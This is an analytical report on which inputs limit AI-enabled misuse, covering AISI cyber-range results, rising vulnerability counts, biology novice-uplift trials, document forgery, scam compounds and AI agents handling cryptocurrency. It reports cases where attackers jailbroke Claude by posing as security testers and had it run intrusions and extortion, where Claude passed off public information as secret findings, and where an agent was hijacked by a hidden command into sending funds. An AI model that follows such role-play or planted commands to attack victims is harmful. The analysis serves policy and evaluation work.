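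Rescorla thinks large platforms could help limit sexual images. If the main AI services refuse to make them and the main social networks refuse to carry them, people will have to use specialised sites or run their own models. Determined abusers will do so, but Rescorla expects the extra difficulty could significantly reduce the number of images that people make and share. That would help most against the kind of casual abuse that Grok made easy.

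## Computer intrusion and biological weapons: skill against access and materials

When people use Grok to make sexual images, the model seems to be the scarce input. The same could be true of computer break-ins and biological weapons, because both have traditionally taken years of training, some of which a model might replace. An intruder can do almost all the work on a computer, and so can a model, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs manual skill, a laboratory and materials.

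### A hardened network for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished a range called The Last Ones, which had weak defences and a way in that AISI had left open on purpose. That month, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

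AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, and this time nobody planted a way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

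| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Both Astra models did original security research, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

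At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used to price past attacks, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of an expert's time. That makes the break-in look very cheap, but to calculate an uplift ratio we would also need to know how human attackers do on the same network, and AISI only compared the models with each other.

The test also supplied several things that a real intruder would have to find. The first was a model without safeguards, since AISI tested both models with OpenAI's cyber protections switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections and vets people who want fewer restrictions. Models without safeguards may not stay scarce for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

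The second was a foothold. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. Real intruders often start from a stolen password or buy access from a criminal who has already broken in. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

Third, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models could have stayed hidden, kept their access or done any damage. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

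AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than this one range could show. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), as quoted by KBY Technologies, the NCSC does not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thinks the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

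Skill still limits attacks on the hardest targets. The security firm Irregular tests whether models can find ways to break real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of those that Irregular calls "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also no elite ones. Intruders still need human experts or a better model to break into targets at the elite level.

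### Twice as many known flaws

AI has also increased the number of known software flaws, which security researchers and companies record in a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. By a different count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI accounts for most of the increase.

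VulnCheck also reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that this share is stable. But the total number of flaws doubled, so a stable share means that the number exploited also doubled. At 1.4% in both years, it would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share of recorded flaws that were exploited fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Compared with the previous six months, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45%, while the number of exploited ones rose by only 10%, to 495. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes a similar gap in figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Over a year, recorded flaws rose by 105%, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%.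 So attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but probably not twice as many.

It is too early to be sure about the autumn, because attackers may not yet have tried to exploit many of the flaws recorded since the end of June. The first-half figures imply about 35,000 recorded flaws by then, so about 65,000 of this year's entries came later. If attackers exploit 1.4% of those too, that will be about 900 flaws, nearly twice as many as in the first half.

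If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, we might expect exploitation to rise about as fast as discovery. The slower rise suggests that flaws were not the main limit, but the comparison has several problems:

- The total is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, points out that more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue, and for this reason it refuses to divide one number by the other.
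- Many of the new entries are flaws that defenders found and fixed. Flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves don't appear in the catalogue until someone notices an attack.
- One flaw can let attackers into a single company or into ten thousand, so the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm.

Google's researchers are also less reassuring than VulnCheck, concluding in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

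### Old weaknesses, more attacks

Intruders often don't need new flaws. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock logged attempts to use flaws recorded in 2017 and 2018. Over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

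British officials' public statements changed during the autumn. In September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

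That last announcement, which Martin covers in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), gives more evidence about which input was scarce. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security testers had written to automate break-ins. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the tools did let them attack faster, more persistently and on a larger scale, at a lower cost.

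If this is right, many attackers already had enough skill and knew enough weaknesses, but they lacked the time to try every weakness on every company, and models now do that work. A shortage of labour rather than skill may therefore have limited attacks on poorly defended organisations, and tests of how well a model finds new flaws would miss most of the effect. But the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, not in the total number of attacks, and some of that rise may come from people who would otherwise have attacked the same companies by hand.

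### Two operations that ran on Claude

Two cases that Anthropic made public in 2025 show how the work is split between a model and people. In August 2025, the company described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It also helped choose which data to take, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

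Claude did most of the work of an extortion business, but the criminal still had to decide to go into extortion, get an account with Anthropic, store the stolen data and collect the ransom. A successful break-in earns nothing if the victim refuses to pay, and somebody has to launder any cryptocurrency that victims do pay. Claude may have made the threats more effective by tailoring them to each victim, but Anthropic's account gives only the sums demanded, not the sums paid, so we can't tell whether the criminal earned more than before.

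In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The group's members picked the targets, built the system that gave Claude its instructions, and approved steps such as moving from examining a network to breaking in. They also had to trick Claude into helping by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

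Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and their time may have limited the campaign more than the number of attacks Claude could run. Another possible explanation for the low success rate is that the 2025 model wasn't good enough. The Zero Energy result makes that explanation more plausible, because models have improved so much since then.

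Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. Anthropic could see what people typed into Claude much better than what they did elsewhere, so it may have underestimated how much of the work people did.

### Spying and sabotage without cash-out

Spies and saboteurs don't need to turn what they take into money. A spy's employer wants the information itself, and a saboteur wants the damage. If they work for a state, it pays their salaries and buys their servers whether or not an operation succeeds. Mule accounts and laundering fees don't limit them at all. (Some state hackers do steal money, as North Korea's do, and they face the same laundering problem as other thieves.)

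To see how much this matters, take an invented group that can break into 40 companies a month, has the staff to go through the data of 15, and can collect and launder five ransoms. If every operation needs one unit of each input, the results are:

| Aim | Inputs needed | Operations a month | If break-ins double to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | break-in, data analysis, ransom | 5 | 5 |
| Spying | break-in, data analysis | 15 | 15 |
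| Sabotage | break-in | 40 | 80 |

A model that only improves the break-ins doubles sabotage here but adds nothing to extortion or spying. If it can also read the stolen files, spying rises too, while extortion stays at five. Real sabotage is usually harder than this, because stopping a factory requires understanding its machines as well as its network. But even if cash-out limits online crime, that is no reason to expect small uplift for sabotage.

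In a blog post, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that all offensive problems are technical problems. This fits spying and sabotage much better than extortion, because getting paid isn't only a technical problem.

Sabotage needs someone who wants to do it. Most criminals would rather make money, and a government that sabotages another country's power stations risks retaliation. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) finds it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want, although it will very probably make them faster and more efficient. The number of people with a motive may therefore limit sabotage more than any input they could buy, and a war could change that number quickly.

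### What a biological weapon needs besides knowledge

A language model can explain a laboratory method, but the reader has to carry it out. Much of what experienced biologists know is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner can read ten descriptions of healthy cells and still not recognise unhealthy ones under a microscope. A failed experiment can also waste several days and use up supplies, whereas a programmer can rerun a failed program a minute later.

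The laboratory and the materials are separate inputs. A university researcher may already have both. An outsider has to build or borrow a laboratory and obtain supplies without making a seller suspicious, and some DNA synthesis companies screen orders. Money helps, but spending it can attract attention.

These inputs are complements, so a model could score very well on biology questions and still add almost nothing to what most people could do. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested this with people in a laboratory.

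### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest such test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and language models, and 76 access to only the internet.

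The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before they were split into two groups, four hours on using language models. The group with AI could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

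The preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are about as consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters as with AI multiplying it by two and a half.

The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

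Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. From this, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main result because it uses much more of the data, but it is somewhat less trustworthy because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

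If success at each of the three core tasks rose by a factor of 1.42 and the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or nearly 2.9. But the same statistical model estimates a factor of only 1.32 for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gains apparently didn't multiply, probably because the AI models helped much more with some tasks than with others. They often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most technical planning, and improvements on the other tasks did little for people who got stuck on that one.

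Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the idea that participants lacked tacit knowledge, which a beginner can pick up by watching someone's hands in a video. But participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although that is an easy way to ask a model whether an experiment is going wrong. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

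### On a screen and at the bench

A second experiment gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. (The paper's figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, which is somewhat larger.) The one exception was a test with long written answers, on which beginners with and without a model had similar scores. With a model's help, beginners often did about as well as experts or better.

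The two experiments had different participants and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 3.5 and 1.42 to the laboratory. But the direction of the gap is what we would expect if hands-on skill limited the people working there. In an on-screen test, the answer is the finished product, and a model can supply all of it. Such a test may measure the model's knowledge well without reliably measuring how much more harm a beginner could do.

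The Active Site trial has a similar gap, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials. Participants had to pick the right supplies from a list, but they didn't have to buy them or explain to a seller why they wanted them. The trial therefore didn't test whether materials limit would-be attackers. Most beginners failed even with a fully equipped laboratory. Outside the trial, they would also have to get the laboratory and materials themselves, so the completion rates probably overstate what beginners could do alone in eight weeks. However, a determined person could take much longer, or ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow.

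### What the trial can't say about experts

Critics of the trial object that it tested the wrong people. Beginners lack the practical skill to use an AI model's advice and the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. A trained biologist has both, and often a laboratory too. The biologist might lack only one piece of specialised knowledge, which an AI model might be able to supply. In the fixed-proportions model, more knowledge helps this biologist a great deal but does nothing for a beginner, who still lacks skill.

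Hong and colleagues partly agree. They write that experts can ask a model better questions and notice its mistakes, and they mention recent demonstrations of AI systems speeding up trained researchers' work. They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Past cases partly support the critics. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with science degrees working on its weapons. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US army laboratory had posted the contaminated letters that killed five people in 2001. But Aum's biological attacks failed even though it had money, graduates and its own laboratories. A degree in a related subject evidently doesn't provide all the skill needed, and we can't tell from the failure whether better advice would have prevented it.

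The argument for worrying about beginners is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million wants to kill huge numbers of people. On average, that gives 300 dangerous people in the general population and 0.2 among the biologists. A dangerous biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous beginner for the two groups to pose the same risk.

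Whether that is realistic depends on how close to zero a beginner's chances are. If a beginner succeeds once in ten million attempts and a biologist once in a hundred, biologists as a group pose about 67 times the danger. Improving the biologists' chances by 10% would add far more risk than improving the beginners' by 42%. If beginners succeed once in ten thousand attempts, they are the more dangerous group, and even modest help for them matters. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The trial's figure of 1.42 is an estimate of how much a model might multiply a beginner's chances on a task, not of how likely a beginner's whole attempt is to succeed without a model.

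AI developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty with caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. The Active Site result is compatible with that judgement, since its interval reaches 2.62 and so doesn't rule out meaningful help either.

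### Where capability binds now

The intrusion and biology tests measured different things. On Zero Energy, the model did the work itself, the tools it needed were already on the computer, and it could retry a failed attempt within minutes. In the Active Site trial, the model could only advise a beginner, who then had to do the work by hand. This probably explains much of the difference between 12 successes out of 12 and 4 out of 77. The rest may be because the trial used models from the middle of 2025, well over a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

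Results like these can go out of date quickly where knowledge is the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never got into Zero Energy, but the next model in AISI's test got in on every attempt. A new trial with current models might well find more uplift on the tasks where the older models gave wrong answers. It is less likely to find that beginners have become much better at manual work, unless the models have learned to guide them by watching through a camera.

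Model capability still limits computer intrusion against the hardest targets. Until this autumn, it also limited attacks on well-defended networks by anyone who couldn't hire experts, and it still limits those who can only get restricted or older models. It matters less for attacks on careless organisations, where attackers can use old weaknesses and models mainly save time. It matters least for extortion by people who can't collect the ransom.

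Beginners trying to make biological weapons seem to be limited more by a lack of practice, laboratories and materials than by a lack of information. Model capability is more likely to limit the small number of trained people who have all three, but the evidence about this group is the thinnest. Laboratory studies before Active Site's were rare and mostly had ten or fewer participants, and Active Site deliberately excluded experienced people.

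## When AI supplies the missing input, and for whom

A beginner in a laboratory lacks practice, while a trained biologist may lack only one piece of knowledge. Offenders in other fields also differ in what they are short of, so the same model can be useless to one and very useful to another. This matters most for the fourth premise, that AI cannot readily supply the binding input and that its supply does not grow quickly when demand rises. An input can stop binding in four ways:

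- AI makes the input, such as a picture of a passport.
- AI replaces the input by doing its work, such as a scam worker's chatting.
- AI makes the rest of the operation cheaper or more profitable, so that the offender can afford to buy more of the input.
- The offender already has plenty of the input, so it never limited that person in the first place.

### Forged documents and invented students

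Many banks and platforms accept a picture of an identity document when someone opens an account online. From about 2021 to 2024, the website OnlyFake sold pictures of fake ones. According to the US Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers used it to generate at least 10,000 false documents, including driving licences for all fifty US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Its operator pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million.

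The announcement doesn't mention AI, but *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on document forgery, describes the documents as AI-generated and puts the price of a licence at about $15. At that price, $1.2 million would pay for 80,000 licences, so either some products cost much more or the site sold far more than 10,000.

A forgery is useful only if it passes the check. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who studies criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated a kit that Nigerian scam rings use against identity checks. Seals (2026) reports in *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana*, written for the news site Dark Reading, that Huber found the fakes very convincing. But an older version of the kit now works less well because companies have started to look for deepfakes, and the sellers have released new versions in response.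 The demonstration doesn't show how often any version succeeds.

The best public figures come from American colleges, where fraudsters enrol "ghost students", who are invented or impersonated, and collect the financial aid. *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid* (Hayes, 2026) reports that nearly a third of applications to California colleges in 2024 were fraudulent and that the fraud cost $13 million. The founder of a company that helps colleges detect such fraud told Fortune (2025) that about 26% of 1.2 million applications, or some 310,000, were fraudulent. If the $13 million and the 310,000 applications describe roughly the same fraud, fraudsters got about $40 per fake application on average, and most applications presumably got them nothing. Something other than the number of applications limited how much they stole.

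The obstacle was probably the identity check, at least once colleges enforced it. The US Department of Education says that colleges used to verify the identity of less than 1% of students. It then made checks compulsory for certain first-time applicants, and says that this stopped more than $1 billion in attempted theft within a year, some of it by "AI bots pretending to be students". The department has a political interest in reporting a large number, and its total includes the full amount of each attempt, even if the college would have rejected the application anyway. It also doesn't say how much of the total came from bots.

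AI may not have been responsible for most of this fraud. In Piedmont Exedra's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, college staff say administrators long blamed bots, but some of the fraud now comes from real people impersonating students. Many fake applications to Los Angeles colleges contain real names, birth dates and addresses, probably leaked or stolen. A model can fill in the form, but it didn't produce those personal details.

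For the crew with the fake trading site, a forged identity can sometimes take the place of a money mule. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes a country where criminals combined details from stolen documents with their own and used the resulting identities to open bank accounts. An account like that has no owner who might keep the money or call the bank. But the Lloyds Bank records suggest that criminals prefer established accounts, and a forged document can't give a new account a history. FATF also describes individual cases without counting them, so forged identities may supply only a small share of the accounts launderers use.

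### Captive workers and chatbots

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he spent his shifts pretending to be a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. According to the Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), he typically chatted with more than 100 people a shift, and in one month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries. He could hardly have done this without the centre's software, which uses American AI models.

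The non-profit C4ADS (2026) examined two sets of such tools in its investigation with the news agency. One translates over 100 languages and includes a chatbot that can play a character with specialist knowledge. The other manages conversations on 15 platforms, generates replies and helps managers monitor the workers. Huber showed similar tools at Black Hat. Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, quotes him as saying that the tools don't automate the attacks but "help some poor person do the scamming".

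The best evidence on why a gang would keep human workers comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 scam compound insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were trafficked workers, and 30 were managers, launderers, AI specialists and other senior people. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked only on finding victims and winning their trust. The remaining 13% talked victims into investing, laundered the money, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

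All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, but none reported that AI had taken over the whole job of winning a victim's trust. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. So in 2025 a gang that wanted more conversations could probably get them more cheaply from captives than from AI, which suggests that labour was not the limiting input for established compounds. But captives also need guards, a building and officials' protection, and a raid can remove all of them at once. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. Some presumably replaced sites that had closed, but gangs would have little reason to build compounds if they expected to do without workers soon.

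Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the work. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners without knowing that one of them was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed it for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more than the human.

The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. But the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than late-2026 models. A current model could probably do most of the chatting.

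Even then, the gang's takings might not rise much at first, because experienced swindlers could become the limiting input. Suppose the 260 or so junior workers in that division win over 50 victims a month and the senior staff have time to take money from 60 (both numbers are invented). If AI triples the number of victims to 150, the gang can still handle only 60, which is 20% more than before. The insiders all said that gangs reserve this last stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

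Seals reports an Interpol estimate that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. But gangs that buy AI tools are probably bigger and better organised than gangs that don't, and much of the difference in profit may have existed before they bought the tools.

Automation could matter most to people without a scam compound. A group of five can't imprison 260 workers or bribe a general, but it could run 260 copies of a chatbot. Automated scams might also attract less attention from governments. Fortune (2025) reports that experts fear foreign governments will lose interest in breaking up the syndicates once fewer of their citizens risk being trafficked.

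### Buying what AI can't make

AI can also ease a shortage by making a scarce input profitable to buy, even if AI can't produce or replace that input. Gressel and colleagues report that gangs often set up fake dating and social media profiles with identities that cost $70–100 each. Suppose an identity costs €90, and a worker who speaks one language earns €80 from the profile before the platform deletes it. The gang won't buy the identity. If AI translation lets the same worker earn €300 from the profile, the gang will buy as many identities as it can get. Whether thefts then rise across the whole market depends on whether higher prices lead sellers to supply more identities. Otherwise, gangs may just pay more for the same number.

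Gangs can easily find places to buy scam materials. Criminal marketplaces sell AI code alongside ready-made scripts and stolen bank details, according to NYU (2025). One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment platform cost a little over $200.

This effect is probably smaller for mule accounts than for cheap identities. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that renting a bank account is cheap in some countries, and a crew that expects to steal tens of thousands of dollars could afford the rent long before AI. If the crew still can't get enough accounts, it presumably lacks willing mules it can trust not to keep the money, and a bigger budget would help only a little. The rent matters much more for thefts of a few hundred dollars.

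AI could help recruiters find those people. A model can write and translate a recruiter's messages and follow them up in hundreds of chats at once. An agent that can persuade 10 of 22 people to install an app might persuade a few to lend their bank accounts. But there is little direct evidence of how many mules recruiters have found this way. In BioCatch's British figures for 2025, mule activity grew much more slowly than scam attempts, which gives no sign that recruiting mules has become as easy as writing messages.

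### The same model in different hands

Europol, as cited by FATF, distinguishes two groups of offenders who use AI. People with little skill use off-the-shelf AI tools to commit crimes that they couldn't manage before. Professionals who run fraud and laundering for organised crime use AI to automate what they already do well. Europol expects the combination to multiply crime.

Suppose that 95 beginners and five established gangs each get a model that doubles the number of victims they can persuade. Without the model, each beginner persuades ten people a month but can collect money from only two, while each gang persuades 20 and could collect from 60. The beginners therefore commit 190 thefts a month and the gangs 100. With the model, the beginners' total stays the same and the gangs' rises to 200. Thefts increase by 34% overall, although 95% of the offenders gain nothing. Researchers who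 studied only typical offenders would conclude that the model had no effect.

States often have even more of the other inputs than gangs do. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and takes most of their pay. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used generative AI to fake South Korean military identity cards for attacks on defence staff.

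In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korea's IT worker scheme had been limited by skill, because each worker needed years of training. It also reported that some workers held technical jobs at large American companies even though they seemed unable to write code or deal with colleagues in English without Claude. The regime already had recruits, managers and people to handle the money, so it could use them all once a model supplied the missing skill. This is perhaps the clearest case of AI supplying the input that had limited misuse. But Anthropic saw the workers' conversations with Claude, not the regime's staff lists, so we don't know how many extra jobs the workers got.

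The scheme also used inputs that no model provided. Christina Chapman, an American, kept dozens of company laptops at her Arizona home so that employers would think the workers were in the United States. US prosecutors said the scheme she took part in involved more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. She went to prison in 2025. If AI lets many more North Koreans do the work, the supply of helpers like her could become what limits the scheme.

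Wages are also much harder to reverse in practice than a transfer from a stolen account, because an employer who is satisfied with the work has no reason to ask the bank for the money back.

### Can an agent hold the money?

If an AI agent could receive, keep and spend stolen money, it might replace money mules and some launderers. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) argue that digital infrastructure "actively impedes" agents from taking part in markets. They follow an entrepreneur who wants to sell software. At almost every step, he has to create an account, prove who he is, type in a code sent to his phone or enter a card number, and all of these checks are designed for human customers.

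For ordinary shopping, an AI agent can act through a person who has already passed the identity check, so the payment system doesn't have to accept a machine as a customer. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several products that let agents buy things for consumers through existing payment networks and bank accounts.

For the same reason, such an agent doesn't solve the crew's problem. It could operate fifty mule accounts, which saves labour, but each account still needs an owner. Agents may be more useful to criminals as targets. If an agent can spend its user's money, a swindler can try to deceive the agent instead of the user. Marino and Juels describe an agent called AIxbt that sent about $100,000 of the cryptocurrency it held to an attacker who had secretly given it a command.

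Marino and Juels think cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm because an agent doesn't need a bank to use it. An agent can have a cryptocurrency wallet as easily as a person can, nobody can reverse a payment, and the wallet doesn't need a name attached. An agent can also set up a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. In their main example, which is hypothetical, an agent told to increase its holdings sets up a pyramid scheme that nobody can switch off. The real incidents they list are mostly blunders, such as an agent sending somebody $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip.

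Marino and Juels are right that an agent can hold money, but that adds less to misuse than it might seem, because a human criminal could already open a wallet without giving a name. An agent can move money faster and more persistently, for instance through a long series of wallets, but the crew still has to turn it into something they can use. Marino and Juels say authorities can still exert control where cryptocurrency becomes ordinary money, such as at exchanges and cash machines. Some issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can also freeze them. But Marino and Juels add that people can choose exchanges with lax checks, and that exchanges will matter less as more sellers accept stablecoins directly.

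There are few figures on how much criminals use agents for payments. O'Reilly reports that Visa found a 25% rise in malicious transactions started by bots in the second half of 2025, and an increase of more than 450% in dark web posts about AI agents. But a bot can be a simple script rather than an AI agent, and the number of posts is a poor measure of how much criminals use agents.

### What remains hard to supply, and for how long

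AI can win a victim's trust more easily than it can create trust between criminals. A model can make a lonely person feel understood, but a launderer wants to know whether a scam crew will pay and whether it is working for the police, and a friendly message is not evidence of either. So launderers and scammers use "guarantee" platforms to hold the money. Smart contracts might take over part of this role, since they can release a payment automatically. But they can't verify that a mule has handed over the cash, so somebody both sides trust still has to report it.

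Legal identity is hard to supply for a similar reason. A generator can make a picture of a passport, but it can't add a person to the government's records. Criminals can steal the identity of someone in those records, as the college frauds show, but they then depend on data thieves and on the victim not noticing.

An AI agent can order laboratory equipment or a hundred laptops, but a person has to provide an address, take delivery and store the goods. An agent with money could hire that person, so this limit is partly a matter of payment and trust.

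Cryptocurrency provides irreversible payment without any AI. The difficulty is getting the victim's money out of a bank that may stop the transfer. A model can help by persuading the victim to insist on the transfer, so this input is a less secure barrier to misuse than the other three.

All of this could change, some of it within months. The finding that captives cost less than AI comes from interviews that ended in 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expected the price of using models to keep falling. Once a model costs less than a captive, gangs may automate the chatting even if models don't improve.

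Limits can also tighten. A fraudster who could easily enrol a ghost student in California in 2024 may find it much harder now, because *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, made digital identity checks compulsory for applicants from 11 August 2026. If new forgery kits defeat those checks, enrolling ghost students will become easier again.

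A claim about which input limits misuse should specify the date and the type of offender. When Gressel and colleagues began their interviews in 2022, ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old. By the time they finished, every insider they asked about AI was using it daily.

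## Designing uplift evaluations that include the other inputs

Tests of AI misuse usually specify the model and the date but rarely the offender's other resources, which can determine how useful the model is.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three questions for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. The first is plausibility, or whether the system can do the harmful task at all. The second is performance, or how well it does the task compared with other methods. The third is observed use, or whether people actually use it that way. For the fake trading site, an expert could test plausibility in an afternoon by getting a model to play the "adviser". Measuring performance takes an experiment, and establishing observed use takes evidence from police files or AI companies' reports.

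Goldstein and Sastry note that the likelihood of misuse also depends on offenders' skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to determine. Experiments on performance often leave these out, so they can show that a model writes better messages than a crew of scammers does without showing that the crew would steal more money by using it.

### Models as advisers and models as workers

In February 2026, AISI published *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a test of how much language models tell would-be fraudsters. It covers romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. The researchers divided each crime into six stages:

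1. planning and preparation
2. gathering information about targets
3. falsifying identities, websites or documents
4. contacting and deceiving targets
5. avoiding detection
6. scaling up to more targets

None of these covers cash-out, which means moving the money. The closest is avoiding detection, which in this scheme means acting without triggering alerts.

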